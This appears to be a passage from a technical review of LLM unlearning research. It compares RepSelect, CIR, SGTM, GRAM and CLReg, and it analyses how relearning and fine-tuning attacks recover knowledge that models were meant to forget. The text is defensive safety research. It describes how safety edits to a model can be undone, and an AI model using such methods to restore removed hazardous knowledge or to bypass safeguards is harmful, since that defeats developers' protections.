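| Model | Original | After unlearning biology | After unlearning animal abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.0% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 78.8% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 49.7% | 49.5% | 49.2% |

The largest drop is half a point. A separate experiment in the paper reports a different MMLU score for the original Llama model, 71.3%, evidently because the test set-up differed. The table doesn't report scores for individual subjects, so it could hide a drop in virology like the one RMU caused.

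### Tuning and the choice of trials

For each method, Sondej and colleagues report the average of the ten best trials out of 30. They chose these trials by post-attack score on the same test items used for the reported results, which makes every method look better than it would on new items. This selection could also favour methods with more variable results, since their best trials would be further above their typical ones.

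To check this, the researchers repeated the comparison with the median trial. Most baselines then removed almost nothing, while RepSelect kept most of its advantage, so choosing the best trials didn't create the gap. But the median is also biased, because it depends on how many of the settings in the search range are sensible. A developer who knows how to tune NPO wouldn't use the settings from its median trial. RepSelect also had only two settings to tune, while the baselines had between two and four, so 30 trials explored RepSelect's range more densely.

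The baselines may also have been at a disadvantage because they could finish well below the disruption limit. Their runs checked disruption after each pass and used the last checkpoint within the limit, while RepSelect can rescale its update to reach the limit almost exactly. In some RMU searches on the earlier set of models, the tuning program chose such a small learning rate that the model never came near the limit. In a separate sweep over disruption budgets, every method ran until it reached its limit, and RepSelect still led on Llama and the biology questions, so this disadvantage probably doesn't explain much of the gap there.

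### Which parts matter

The ablations test the argument about shared representations more directly than the baselines do. Sondej and colleagues dropped the adapter and the long tuning search, and scaled each version's update to the same disruption limit. Without the collapse, the method is a single step of plain gradient ascent. Nearly every version of the collapse beat it, except one that shrank only output gradients, using directions from retain text. Since the loss, the number of steps and the disruption limit were the same for every version, the better result must come from where the update falls.

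Another ablation confined the update to one band of gradient components at a time. Updates in lower-variance bands generally produced more forgetting before the attack, and the attack reversed less of it. This is good evidence for placing the edits in those bands. It also qualifies the layer 10 estimate that the strongest components offer the most forgetting per unit of damage, because that estimate compared single directions. The last band contains every component beyond the top 1,024, potentially thousands of directions. Each may contribute little, but together they can produce more forgetting than a few strong ones.

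With directions from the forget set, results improved steadily as the number of collapsed components rose to 128, then changed little up to 1,024. RepSelect's default of 512 is well inside this flat range, so this setting doesn't need careful tuning.

Collapsing both sides worked better than collapsing one, and an earlier version of the paper attributed this to filtering output gradients as well as activations. The latest version gives a simpler explanation for directions that come from the forget gradient itself. Each input direction in the SVD has exactly one partner on the output side, so shrinking either side has the same effect. Shrinking both applies the same factor twice, which strengthens the filter rather than adding a second one. In the three-direction example, dividing by the squared singular values on the input side alone would also give final strengths of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.

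Removing the adapter made little difference on the biology questions but consistently hurt the results on animal abuse. Sondej and colleagues explain that the models show biological knowledge by default, whereas earlier training has already suppressed much of the abusive behaviour. Taking more steps didn't help. In early experiments, longer runs caused more forgetting before the attack but less after it. The naive multi-pass version was unstable, and a version stabilised with the NPO loss did no better than a single step.

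### The recommended variant

By default, RepSelect keeps CIR's rule that directions common in the forget set are probably irrelevant, but the latest ablations suggest the opposite when the collapse is stronger.

Sondej and colleagues now recommend taking the SVD of the gradient on *retain* text and shrinking the forget gradient by $\lambda_{\min}^2/\lambda_i^2$ on each side. For singular values of 10, 5 and 1, the factors are 0.01, 0.04 and 1. The retain directions don't line up with those of the forget gradient, so scaling the two sides now has different effects. A part of the update along the strongest retain direction on the input side and the weakest on the output side shrinks to a hundredth of its size, and a part along the strongest direction on both sides shrinks to a ten-thousandth.

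With squared values, collapsing both sides beat collapsing either side alone in 14 of 15 combinations of model and forget set. Retain directions beat forget directions on RWKU, sycophancy and animal abuse for all three models. On RWKU with Qwen, for example, the post-attack score was 23.8% with retain directions and 37.5% with forget directions. On the two WMDP sets, retain directions scored within 0.8 percentage points of forget directions.

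The recommended variant also has a better theoretical basis, since it approximates the constrained optimum $\Sigma_g^{-1}\nabla_W L\,\Sigma_a^{-1}$ within the top 512 directions. It estimates the variances on retain text from squared singular values, which is inexact because gradients from different tokens can partly cancel when summed. Directions outside the top 512 keep a factor of 1, as if they all had the variance of the 512th. This prevents very large steps, much as damping does in K-FADE.

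The recommended variant changes what "irrelevant" means. It measures what matters for benign text on benign text itself, instead of guessing from frequency in the forget set, so the developer needs a retain set. This also brings RepSelect closer to methods that protect retain directions, which Sondej and colleagues had contrasted with their own.

The old rule does nearly as well for hazardous facts, probably because each fact appears in only three of several hundred sentences. The elements that recur throughout such a forget set are mostly vocabulary, sentence form and general biology. RWKU has about 80 passages for each famous person, so the person also recurs, and collapsing common directions removes part of the target from the update. The same problem should arise when the target is a tendency present in every example.

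Another possible explanation is that the three forget sets on which retain directions won also have closely matched retain sets. The RWKU retain set contains passages about ten other famous people. The sycophancy set contains impartial answers to the same prompts, and the animal abuse set contains rewritten examples in which "torture" becomes "nurture", for example. The WMDP retain sets are ordinary web pages that differ from the forget sentences in both form and length. Matched text may make it easier to find what harmful and benign examples share. Testing the tendencies with unmatched web text, or the hazardous facts with matched benign ones, would separate the two explanations.

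The headline ratios come from the default version, not the recommended one. Sondej and colleagues chose the recommended version after seeing its results on these 15 combinations, where they tested it without the adapter. How much it would improve results on the main grid or on a new forget set is still unknown.

### Knowledge and tendencies

The later paper's experiments on two tendencies are a first test of Sondej and Yang's worry that a method that leaves common representations intact may also leave a tendency intact.

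The gains are clearly smaller on animal abuse, where Sondej and colleagues report a 13% drop in post-attack probability relative to the original model, compared with 77% for Llama on biology. Before the attack, RepSelect had lowered Llama's probability of the abusive responses from 15.6% to 12.8%. When the attacker used a relearning method adapted to RepSelect's filter, the probability was 13.8%, compared with 16.5% for the original model and 13.3% for NPO.

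Before any attack, baselines can also suppress this tendency more than RepSelect does. The NPO run on Llama reached 12.4%, slightly below RepSelect. On Qwen, RMU lowered the probability from 12.8% to 3.4%, while RepSelect lowered it only to 9.0%. RepSelect did better under the standard fine-tuning attack, which almost completely reversed the baselines' forgetting, in some cases within a single pass.

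The experiment with bands of components gives the objection more support. On Qwen, unlike in the other cases, updates in the higher-variance bands initially removed more of the abusive tendency. Part of the tendency therefore seems to lie in directions that are common in the forget set, as Sondej and Yang feared. But the relearning attack restored more of what those updates had removed, so editing those bands didn't make the forgetting last either.

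However, the default method can't be editing only the peculiarities of individual examples, because it also works on animal abuse test prompts it has not seen. With ten forget examples, it achieved more than half of its largest reduction on these prompts, and 90 examples were enough for the full effect. Something that generalises across examples must therefore survive the collapse. This is less surprising given that RepSelect shrinks common directions instead of deleting them, and leaves everything outside the top 512 unchanged.

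The comparison with hazardous facts puts the tendencies at some disadvantage. On WMDP, the forget set contains the facts that the test covers, so unlearning doesn't have to generalise to new content. The attacker's training texts also leave those facts out, whereas every abusive response in the attacker's set demonstrates the tendency. Even a model that had never been abusive could learn to be from 371 examples, so some recovery on animal abuse is new learning, which no edit made beforehand can fully prevent.

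Small changes in the score are also hard to interpret. Most words in an abusive response are ordinary English and should stay as likely as before. If one token in ten becomes four times less likely and the rest don't change, the geometric mean falls by 13%. That would be a real obstacle to abusive advice. But a slight change to every token could produce the same 13% fall, and that might only be a change in style.

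In an earlier version of the paper, Sondej and colleagues argue that small drops in token probability compound over a long answer, so a 10% drop per token makes a given 50-token response more than 99% less likely. The arithmetic is right, but any particular long response was already extremely unlikely. At an average token probability of 15.6%, the probability of 50 exact tokens is about $10^{-40}$. Users care whether the model gives any abusive answer, and finding that out requires sampling answers and judging them.

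Retain directions address the original objection only for some tendencies. Advice on hurting animals is common in its forget set but rare in benign text, so a filter based on retain text leaves much of the target available to unlearn. But novels, histories and news reports all describe deception, and a model needs to represent it to understand them, so a filter that protects those texts may also protect the tendency to deceive. Sycophancy is closer to deceptiveness in this respect, since flattery overlaps with ordinary politeness and agreement. Neither the animal-harm test nor the sycophancy test shows that the method could remove deceptiveness or power-seeking.

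RepSelect also edits only MLP modules because, according to Sondej and colleagues, models form concepts there. This reasoning fits facts better than habits such as agreeing with the user, which may depend on how attention modules carry the user's stated opinion to the answer. The researchers list attention as future work.

### An independent test of the collapse

No independent group appears to have replicated RepSelect. The closest result is for CIR. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran CIR's collapse on Llama-3.1-8B with two losses. The table gives their results on the WMDP cybersecurity questions.

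| Method | Rise in WikiText loss | MMLU | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 20.7% | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| RMU with collapse | 0.6% | 64.1% | 28.0% | 50.5% |
| MLP-breaking loss | 13.2% | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| MLP-breaking loss with collapse | 0.1% | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |

These runs include the MLP-breaking loss without its filter, the comparison missing from the CIR paper. Alone, that loss did a great deal of damage, and relearning restored nearly all the lost accuracy. Adding the collapse removed almost all of the damage and lowered accuracy after relearning by 18.6 points, to 37.2%. This is very close to the 37.4% that Sondej and Yang reported for the best layers in their search, although the disruption levels differed.

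With RMU, the collapse reduced the damage just as sharply for about the same initial forgetting. This strongly supports the claim that shared directions cause the harm to benign capabilities. But accuracy after relearning fell by only 4.1 points, so sparing those directions isn't enough by itself to make forgetting deep, and the choice of loss still matters.

Xiao and colleagues also tried removing the dominant components from a layer's output before computing the loss, without filtering the weight update. This lowered post-relearning accuracy by less than one point with RMU and by 3.8 points with the MLP-breaking loss. Most of the damage remained, probably because each weight update combines output gradients with activations. Changing the loss alters the gradients, but every update still contains the unfiltered activations, including whatever they share with benign text.

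This second group's evidence covers only knowledge, so the results on tendencies rest on one team's experiments. All of these experiments vary the algorithm and keep the model the same. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) instead applies fixed unlearning methods to models trained with different degrees of entanglement.

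## Experiments that change the model: separating knowledge before unlearning

An unlearning run combines a model, a set of texts and an algorithm. Most of the evidence on entanglement comes from changing the texts or the algorithm while keeping the model fixed, but neither change isolates entanglement. Adding CIR's collapse to RMU moves the update away from shared directions, but it also changes how large an update the developer needs for the same forgetting. Different texts differ in wording and form as well as in overlap.

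In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (September 2026), Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt applied the same unlearning algorithms, with the same texts, to six models that differ in how separately they store biology knowledge. They controlled this separation during training by adapting a method from *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues.

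### Selective Gradient Masking

Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) reserves a small part of the network for one subject before training starts. Each of the six models has 254 million parameters and 16 layers. In each layer, one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP hidden units are reserved for biology. Training then handles each Wikipedia article according to its subject.

| Articles | Weights used for prediction | Weights that learn |
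|---|---|---|
| All biology articles | All | Biology part only |
| A random 10% of other articles | All except the biology part | All except the biology part |
| The remaining 90% of other articles | All | All |

For a biology article, the model predicts each token with all its weights, and backpropagation computes gradients for all of them. SGTM then sets the gradients to zero except in the weights reserved for biology, so only those weights can store what the model learns from the article. The model also processes some articles with the reserved weights switched off, which trains the other weights to work without them.

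After training, Shilov and colleagues delete the biology part by setting its weights to zero. Wybitul and colleagues keep it, because they need models that still know biology and can unlearn it.

### Six degrees of separation

The six models apply SGTM in the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of their training steps. Mixing masked and ordinary steps throughout the run would have separated biology strongly even at low percentages, because of an effect called absorption. Once the reserved part contains useful biology features, the model also uses them on biology texts in unmasked steps, and further learning tends to happen there too.

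To check the separation, Wybitul and colleagues averaged the final layer's hidden vectors over each test text, which gives one point per text, and compared the points from two subjects. One metric divides the spread within the subjects by the distance between them. The other two, maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced Wasserstein distance, measure how much the distributions of the two sets of points differ. By all three metrics, biology moved farther from unrelated subjects as the share of masked steps rose. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, so the six models fall roughly into two groups of three.

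The training schedule probably explains much of this. After a short warm-up, the learning rate falls along a cosine curve. If it ends at zero, the last 20% of steps account for about 2% of the learning rate summed over training, the last 40% for about 12%, and the last 60% for about 35%. The 20% model therefore had very little chance to reorganise what it had already learned.

As a control, the researchers measured the distance between unrelated subjects and biology's neighbours (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment), two groups that the training had treated alike. This distance also grew, but only a quarter to a third as much. They suspect absorption, since medical articles contain biology that nobody labelled as biology.

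### Damage at equal forgetting

Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to each model. Weighted gradient ascent (WGA) raises the loss on biology, with extra weight on tokens the model predicts confidently, and lowers the loss on other articles. Weight divergence regularisation (WDR) trains on the other articles while pushing the weights away from their starting values. The third method is RMU. The researchers tried four to six settings per method, with five random seeds each, and kept the best trade-offs.

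They compared the models when the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, meaning the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third. The table shows how much greater the damage was in the model without masking than in the most separated models.

| Method | Damage to unrelated subjects | Damage to neighbouring subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
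| WDR | About 1.3 times as much, errors overlap | Same ordering, errors overlap |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear ordering |

Under WGA, separation protected the neighbouring subjects of medicine and chemistry. This result is especially useful because no method trained on texts from those subjects during unlearning, so the protection did not come from the retain set.

WDR's smaller effect may be because it uses no biology text during unlearning, so it isn't affected by where the gradients from biology fall. It pushes all the weights away from their starting values, and the model's biology knowledge deteriorates because nothing restores it.

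RMU did much less damage to retained capabilities than the other methods, and about a hundredth as much as WDR. The 20% model was an exception under RMU because it did about as well as the most separated models, although it belongs to the less separated group and barely had time to change. Either some other property of that model reduced the damage, or the damage is so small that chance differences between models can change their ranking. The separation metrics may also miss what affects RMU's damage, since they describe the final layer and RMU edits layers 5 to 7.

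### What else the masking may have changed

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training may have changed other properties besides entanglement. The most obvious is where the knowledge is stored, since SGTM also confines biology to a small, fixed set of weights. In a model trained on English and Spanish stories, Shilov and colleagues found that Spanish text produced its largest gradients, relative to the size of the weights, in the part reserved for Spanish, even with masking switched off. An ordinary unlearning method might therefore edit mostly the biology weights, even if it isn't designed to target them.

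Masking also trains the rest of the network to work without the biology part, which resembles the damage unlearning will do. Because the reserved part is small, heavily masked models may also store less biology knowledge, or store it less robustly. Measuring each model against its own starting loss doesn't remove this difference.

The experiment is the most direct support so far for claim (b), that sharing causes the damage, because neither the texts nor the algorithms can explain the differences between models. But each level of masking has only one trained model, and the five seeds vary only the unlearning. The experiment also has no relearning test, so it doesn't show whether separation makes forgetting deeper.

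### Location without separation

Localization is where in the weights a model stores a piece of knowledge, and entanglement is how much that storage overlaps with the storage of other knowledge. Localization doesn't determine entanglement. A fact might be stored in a few weights that benign text also depends on, or spread across the whole network along directions that no other text uses.

Researchers have tested localization more often than entanglement, with mixed results. *LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) reports that Lee and colleagues (2025) found that successful unlearning did not depend causally on editing the weights that localization techniques select. One possible reason is that the techniques pick the wrong weights. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) proposes choosing weights by their function instead, and hypothesizes that edits should target the stage at which a model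 looks up a fact. If an edit only blocks a later stage from reading the fact out of the hidden vectors, an attacker could find another way to read it.

Researchers can't check such choices in an ordinary model, because nobody knows where its knowledge is stored. Boglioni and colleagues therefore chose the location themselves. They further trained two models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on the personal details of invented people, such as phone numbers and birth cities. They divided the people into six groups and let the texts about each group update only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups form the forget set, and the other three form the retain set.

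Current unlearning methods did well when judged by the models' answers, but they mostly failed to identify the weights that held the forget set, and attacks could recover its details. When the researchers specified which weights a simple gradient method should edit, it erased the details well and resisted the attacks.

This success makes the graded suite harder to interpret. In LACUNA, general text updated all the weights throughout training, so the weights that held a person's phone number were also used for ordinary language. Knowing their location still helped a great deal. Where the six models store biology could therefore explain some of the benefit that Wybitul and colleagues attribute to disentanglement. Separating the two effects would require another suite of models that store biology in equally few weights but differ in how much other subjects use those weights.

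### Pushing forget features away in a finished model

Retraining a model just to separate its knowledge is expensive. Tang and Khanna (2026), in *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, try to separate it in a finished model with an extra loss term called CLReg. For each forget text they average the hidden vectors of a late layer and scale the result to length one, giving a vector $\mathbf{z}$. A paraphrase of the same text gives $\mathbf{z}^+$, and a retain text gives $\mathbf{n}$. Up to a constant factor, the loss for the three is

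$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{z}^+-\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{n}}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss reacts. The loss is low when the forget text lies closer to its paraphrase than to the retain text. A gradient step moves $\mathbf{z}$ in the direction $\mathbf{z}^+-\mathbf{n}$, towards the paraphrase and away from the benign text.

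Tang and Khanna prove that such a step always reduces the similarity between $\mathbf{z}$ and a single retain vector, as long as the paraphrase and the retain text have different vectors. In practice, they compare each forget text with 32 retain texts, and the matching condition held in 94% of the updates they logged. The proof also assumes that only $\mathbf{z}$ changes. In a real model, all the vectors depend on the same weights, so they present the proof only as motivation.

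The researchers added CLReg to five existing methods on five benchmark settings and measured the harmonic mean of a forgetting score and a score for retained ability, which is low if either score is low. This overall score rose in all 25 cases. With SimNPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU's fictitious authors, it rose from 0.774 to 0.813, while the entanglement metric fell from 20.2 to 5.9. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, SimNPO with CLReg reached 0.674, about the same as RMU's published 0.677. However, the versions with CLReg got more tuning, because the researchers tuned each base method first and then searched over CLReg's own settings.

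An unlearning method's overall score can improve even when the model loses more of the knowledge it should retain. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, CLReg cut SimNPO's entanglement from 92.2 to 11.1, the largest drop in the study. The overall score rose because the model forgot much more, but the score for retained knowledge fell from 0.478 to 0.424. Without a comparison at equal forgetting, this result doesn't show whether the separation protected knowledge of the retained articles.

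CLReg normally works alongside the forget loss, so its benefit could come from an additional push to forget. Tang and Khanna therefore applied the two in sequence to a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They first trained it for five passes with CLReg and the retain loss, then removed CLReg and ran an unmodified unlearning method for ten passes. As a control, they ran that method alone for 15 passes.

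| Method | 10 passes | 15 passes | 5 passes of shaping, then 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.771 |
| NPO | 0.648 | 0.654 | 0.704 |

Shaping helped beyond the effect of longer training, by 0.037 with SimNPO and 0.050 with NPO. But the shaping passes had already removed much of the target before any forget loss was applied, lowering the extraction strength of the facts to be forgotten from 0.890 to 0.434. Utility also fell, from 0.666 to 0.637. The unlearning method therefore started from a model that had better separated representations but had also forgotten part of the material. A stronger control would first reduce extraction strength to 0.434 without changing entanglement.

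CLReg also slowed relearning for SimNPO and GradDiff when Tang and Khanna fine-tuned the models on 40 forgotten examples, but did not prevent it. The NPO models hardly relearned in this test, with or without CLReg.

### Deleting a module instead of unlearning it

SGTM was first developed to remove knowledge, and it builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues. Gradient routing lets a developer choose which parts of a network can learn from each piece of training data. After training, the developer can delete a part along with what it has learned.

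Cloud and colleagues proposed that this works with incomplete labels because of absorption, in which the model uses the routed features wherever they help, leaving less error for other parts of the network to learn from. In one test, they sent the gradients for only the word "California" to one dimension of the residual stream. Words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" also came to align with that dimension, though the researchers had not routed the gradients for those words.

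They tested a crude version on their largest language model, which has 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 words related to virology to 80 MLP dimensions in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those dimensions. The loss rose by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion initially hurt performance more on the text it was meant to spare. After a short repair on web text and retraining on two hazardous examples, the remaining increases were 0.18 on hazardous text and 0.03 on web text. The loss then rose more on hazardous text, as intended, but this result depends on the repair.

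SGTM reduces this problem by masking gradients at a different point. The earlier method blocked gradients at the activations, which also distorted the gradients that reached earlier layers and still let target texts update some of the shared weights. SGTM computes every gradient normally and discards the unwanted ones just before updating the weights.

Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with filtering Wikipedia articles out of the training data. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict one also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given loss on other subjects, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. Filtering whole articles misses the biology inside articles about other subjects, while absorption moves some of it into the reserved part. SGTM also reduced general knowledge as much as if training had used 5 or 6% less compute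 (the paper gives both figures). Its loss on neighbouring subjects was between those of the two filtered models, so deleting the biology part removed more knowledge of medicine and chemistry than the weak filter did.

The Spanish experiment measured leakage, the knowledge that remains after deletion because the model learned it without masking. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens without masking. After the deletion, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

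### GRAM: modules that a developer can switch off

SGTM gives a developer two versions of a model, one with knowledge of the target subject and one without. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several subjects, which a developer can switch on and off independently. AE Studio, a software company, developed the method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), in collaboration with Anthropic.

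GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every MLP layer, next to a large core that is always active. The layer adds the core's output to those of the active modules. When the model trains on virology text, for example, it uses the core and the virology module. Every batch of this text updates the module, but only some batches update the core. In the main experiment, which used an 800-million-parameter model, half of them did. The separation is therefore partial, and the developer can trade some of it for better performance.

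The sensitive subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialised code. Each made up about a quarter of a percent of the training text. Deleting a subject's module reduced performance on that subject about as much as leaving it out of training, and left general performance almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on 512 short texts then improved performance on the subject little more than it did in models that had never seen it. The same fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on the texts to be forgotten as uncertain as possible.

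Roland and colleagues report performance as a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary training run that would give the same loss. A ratio of 0.6 means the model has the same loss as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training. The ratio never gets close to zero for a removed subject such as virology, because most words in a virology paper are ordinary English, which the model can still predict.

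GRAM and filtering differ most clearly when labels are missing. When the researchers removed half of the labels, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. Real labels are often poor. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that finds 98% of the relevant texts, but more than half of the texts it flags are harmless.

With full labels, a simpler approach did about as well as GRAM. In that approach, the developer trains on filtered data, freezes the model and adds a LoRA adapter for each sensitive subject. GRAM did better when several modules were active together, and one training run gives 16 possible combinations of its four modules.

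Both approaches performed about as well as filtering at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. As the models grew, their performance on the removed subjects fell further behind that of ordinary models of the same size. However, Roland and colleagues note in their accompanying blog post that larger models still did better on the removed subjects than smaller ones.

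Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that none of the company's production models use GRAM and that the company is unsure whether any will. It is also unknown how well the separation would hold up under instruction tuning, the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

### Separating in advance or repairing afterwards

So far, separating knowledge during training has made it harder to recover than repairs after training have. When Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned their models on biology, the RMU model recovered the forgotten knowledge after 50 steps, while the SGTM model took 350, the same as the strictly filtered model. But these comparisons used weak repairs, RMU and MaxEnt, which don't filter shared directions out of their updates. Neither study included CIR or RepSelect, which were designed to do so, so the advantage over the best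 available repair is unmeasured.

Separation also requires a developer to choose the subjects and label enough of the text before training, so if an unexpected danger turns up later, the developer can only repair the trained model.

Tendencies are harder to separate in advance because they don't come with a subject label. In the nearest test, a small simulation, Cloud and colleagues trained an agent to walk to a diamond or a ghost on a five-by-five grid, with a separate module for each behaviour. With labels on 5% of the squares, the diamond module did about as well as other training methods did with six times as many labels. This is encouraging for behaviours that someone can recognise in at least some cases, but walking to one of two destinations on a grid is far simpler than deception in a language model.

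Some overlap may be impossible to remove at any stage, because making a vaccine and making a pathogen require much of the same biology, however a model stores it. Cloud and colleagues claim only that routing may offer a better trade-off, and Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may not exist for capabilities that overlap heavily.

The two approaches could also be combined. A developer might keep all of biology in one module and later unlearn only the hazardous facts inside it, which would protect history and geography from the edit. But those facts would still share the module with harmless virology, and packing a whole subject into a few weights could make the two more entangled. Wybitul and colleagues separated biology from everything else, so their suite can't show how selective an edit within biology would be.

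## Whether the forgotten content can be recovered

If Sondej and Yang's diagnosis is right, training on other text from the same field should bring the hazardous facts back, even if that text doesn't contain them, because it repairs the shared representations that unlearning broke. Unlearning that changes only what is specific to each fact should leave such training little to repair.

Facts may also return because unlearning left them intact and only trained the model not to state them. A few examples of answering similar questions could then undo this suppression. The two explanations imply that different texts should restore the facts. Ordinary biology pages could repair damaged biology concepts, but they should do less to reverse suppression because they contain no hazardous answers.

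### Retraining on separate facts

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal with a thought experiment. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the training texts and the trained weights would have been different. If unlearning fully removes the date, the unlearned weights should contain no information about which year is correct, meaning that the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero. Nobody can compute this for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by trying to recover the facts.

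They used a version of WMDP without duplicates, subjects from MMLU, and questions about the dates of 20th-century events. They divided each set into five groups of 157 questions and unlearned all five, mainly from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using GradDiff, RMU or training on wrong answers. Then they retrained the model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

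For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% in every case. This slightly understates how much unlearning removed, because a model can guess. If the original model answers 60% of four-choice questions correctly, a model that had lost all the knowledge would still get 25%, a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% means an accuracy of about 53%, so unlearning would have removed about a fifth of the knowledge beyond guessing, rather than an eighth, and left most of it in place.

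Deeb and Roger's main comparison let accuracy on retained questions fall by up to 5% of its original value, and Sondej and Yang blame this allowance for the poor robustness. Deeb and Roger retrained the model on other facts from the forget set, which it had also unlearned, and not on unrelated biological text, as Sondej and Yang describe. The retraining could therefore have repaired shared concepts or reversed a general suppression of such answers. The result shows that the information survived but doesn't explain why it was so easy to recover.

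Deeb and Roger got a different result with invented facts. They fine-tuned a model on random birthdays and then applied unlearning. When they used GradDiff or trained on wrong answers, the recovery rate was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so these two methods had removed nearly all of the inserted information. RMU's recovery rate stayed high. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, which makes the changes easy to undo. They tested only one such dataset, but if they are right, benchmarks such as TOFU, which insert their facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

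The test can also miss facts that are still in the model, which matters especially for selective methods. Retraining on some facts brings back others when the edit has hidden them all in the same way. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on some might not bring back the rest, even though every fact was still there. CIR and RepSelect try to edit what distinguishes one fact from another, so a low post-attack score could mean either that they removed the facts or that they hid each one separately.

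An artificial example partly addresses this concern. Deeb and Roger taught a model birthdays using only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and trained the second half to hide some people's birthdays but not others'. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining quickly brought it back to 83%, so the test can uncover hiding specific to individual people, at least in this case.

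### Forgetting before and after the damage begins

Sondej and Yang looked for a point at which forgetting stops being durable. They ran 50 unlearning runs on Llama-3.1-8B with the WMDP cybersecurity questions, using variants of CIR with different losses, learning rates and numbers of collapsed components. In each run they noted the accuracy reached before the retain loss had risen by 0.1%, continued unlearning, and then fine-tuned the model on other facts. Fine-tuning raised accuracy again, but usually no higher than its level at the 0.1% mark, so the forgetting gained before that mark usually lasted. For example, if accuracy had fallen from 55% to 42% by the mark and later to 30%, fine-tuning would usually bring it back to 42% at most.

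The researchers found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, choosing the highest value at which the pattern held. A threshold chosen this way will fit the runs used to choose it, so the rule needs testing on new ones. The paper calls the rule a "robustness guarantee", which is too strong. Every run also used some form of CIR, so the result is little evidence about GradDiff or RMU.

Other things also increase along with disruption during a run, and forgetting after the threshold comes from later steps. The rival explanation in the group's progress report is that unlearning switches a capability off early. That would also make later forgetting shallow, whichever representations the steps changed.

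RepSelect's results don't follow the rule. When Sondej and colleagues raised the limit on WikiText KL divergence for Llama on the biology questions, the answer probability after fine-tuning fell from 7.7% at a limit of 0.003 to 3.8% at the standard 0.01 and 0.5% at 0.3. The standard limit already corresponds to a 0.4% rise in WikiText loss, yet the additional forgetting lasted. General damage may explain part of the low score at 0.3, but the model was still nearly intact at 0.01. The 0.1% threshold therefore seems specific to the CIR experiments.

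### Where unlearning and relearning change the weights

If relearning reverses unlearning by repairing the same representations, both should change the weights along the same directions. Sondej and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on forget data for 50 steps and measured what share of the update at layer 10 lay in the top 50 forget PCs. They compared this share with the shares for the updates made by four baselines and RepSelect.

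| Update | Share in the top 50 forget PCs |
|---|---|
| Relearning | 34% |
| GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and UNDIAL | 33–41% |
| RepSelect | About 6% |

The contrast is larger on Qwen3.5-9B, where the share of the update in the top 50 forget PCs is 50–62% for relearning and the baselines and about 4% for RepSelect. As in the measurements on other models, these percentages count only the part of each update within the leading forget PCs. An even spread over the first 400 would put 12.5% in the top 50.

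RepSelect clearly edits different directions from the baselines. The match between the baselines and relearning is weaker evidence that relearning reverses the baselines' edits, because two updates can each have a third of their squared length in the same 50 dimensions and still be at right angles. Measuring the cosine similarity between the relearning update and the reverse of the unlearning update could test this.

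Some of the match arises because relearning and the baselines both compute gradients on hazardous text, and those gradients are built from activations that, by definition, vary most along the top forget PCs. Two thirds of the measured relearning update lies outside the top 50 PCs, so an attacker may still be able to undo an edit that avoids them.

### The robustness proposition

Sondej and colleagues support their argument with a proposition about a single MLP matrix. Let $G$ be the summed forget gradient, with singular values $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ and input directions $\mathbf{v}_1,\mathbf{v}_2,\dots$ They assume that the unlearning update has no component along the first $k$ input directions, and that the relearning update is proportional to the forget gradient, $\Delta W_{\text{relearn}}=cG$. The share of the relearning update that can interfere with the unlearning update is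 then

$$\epsilon_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}.$$

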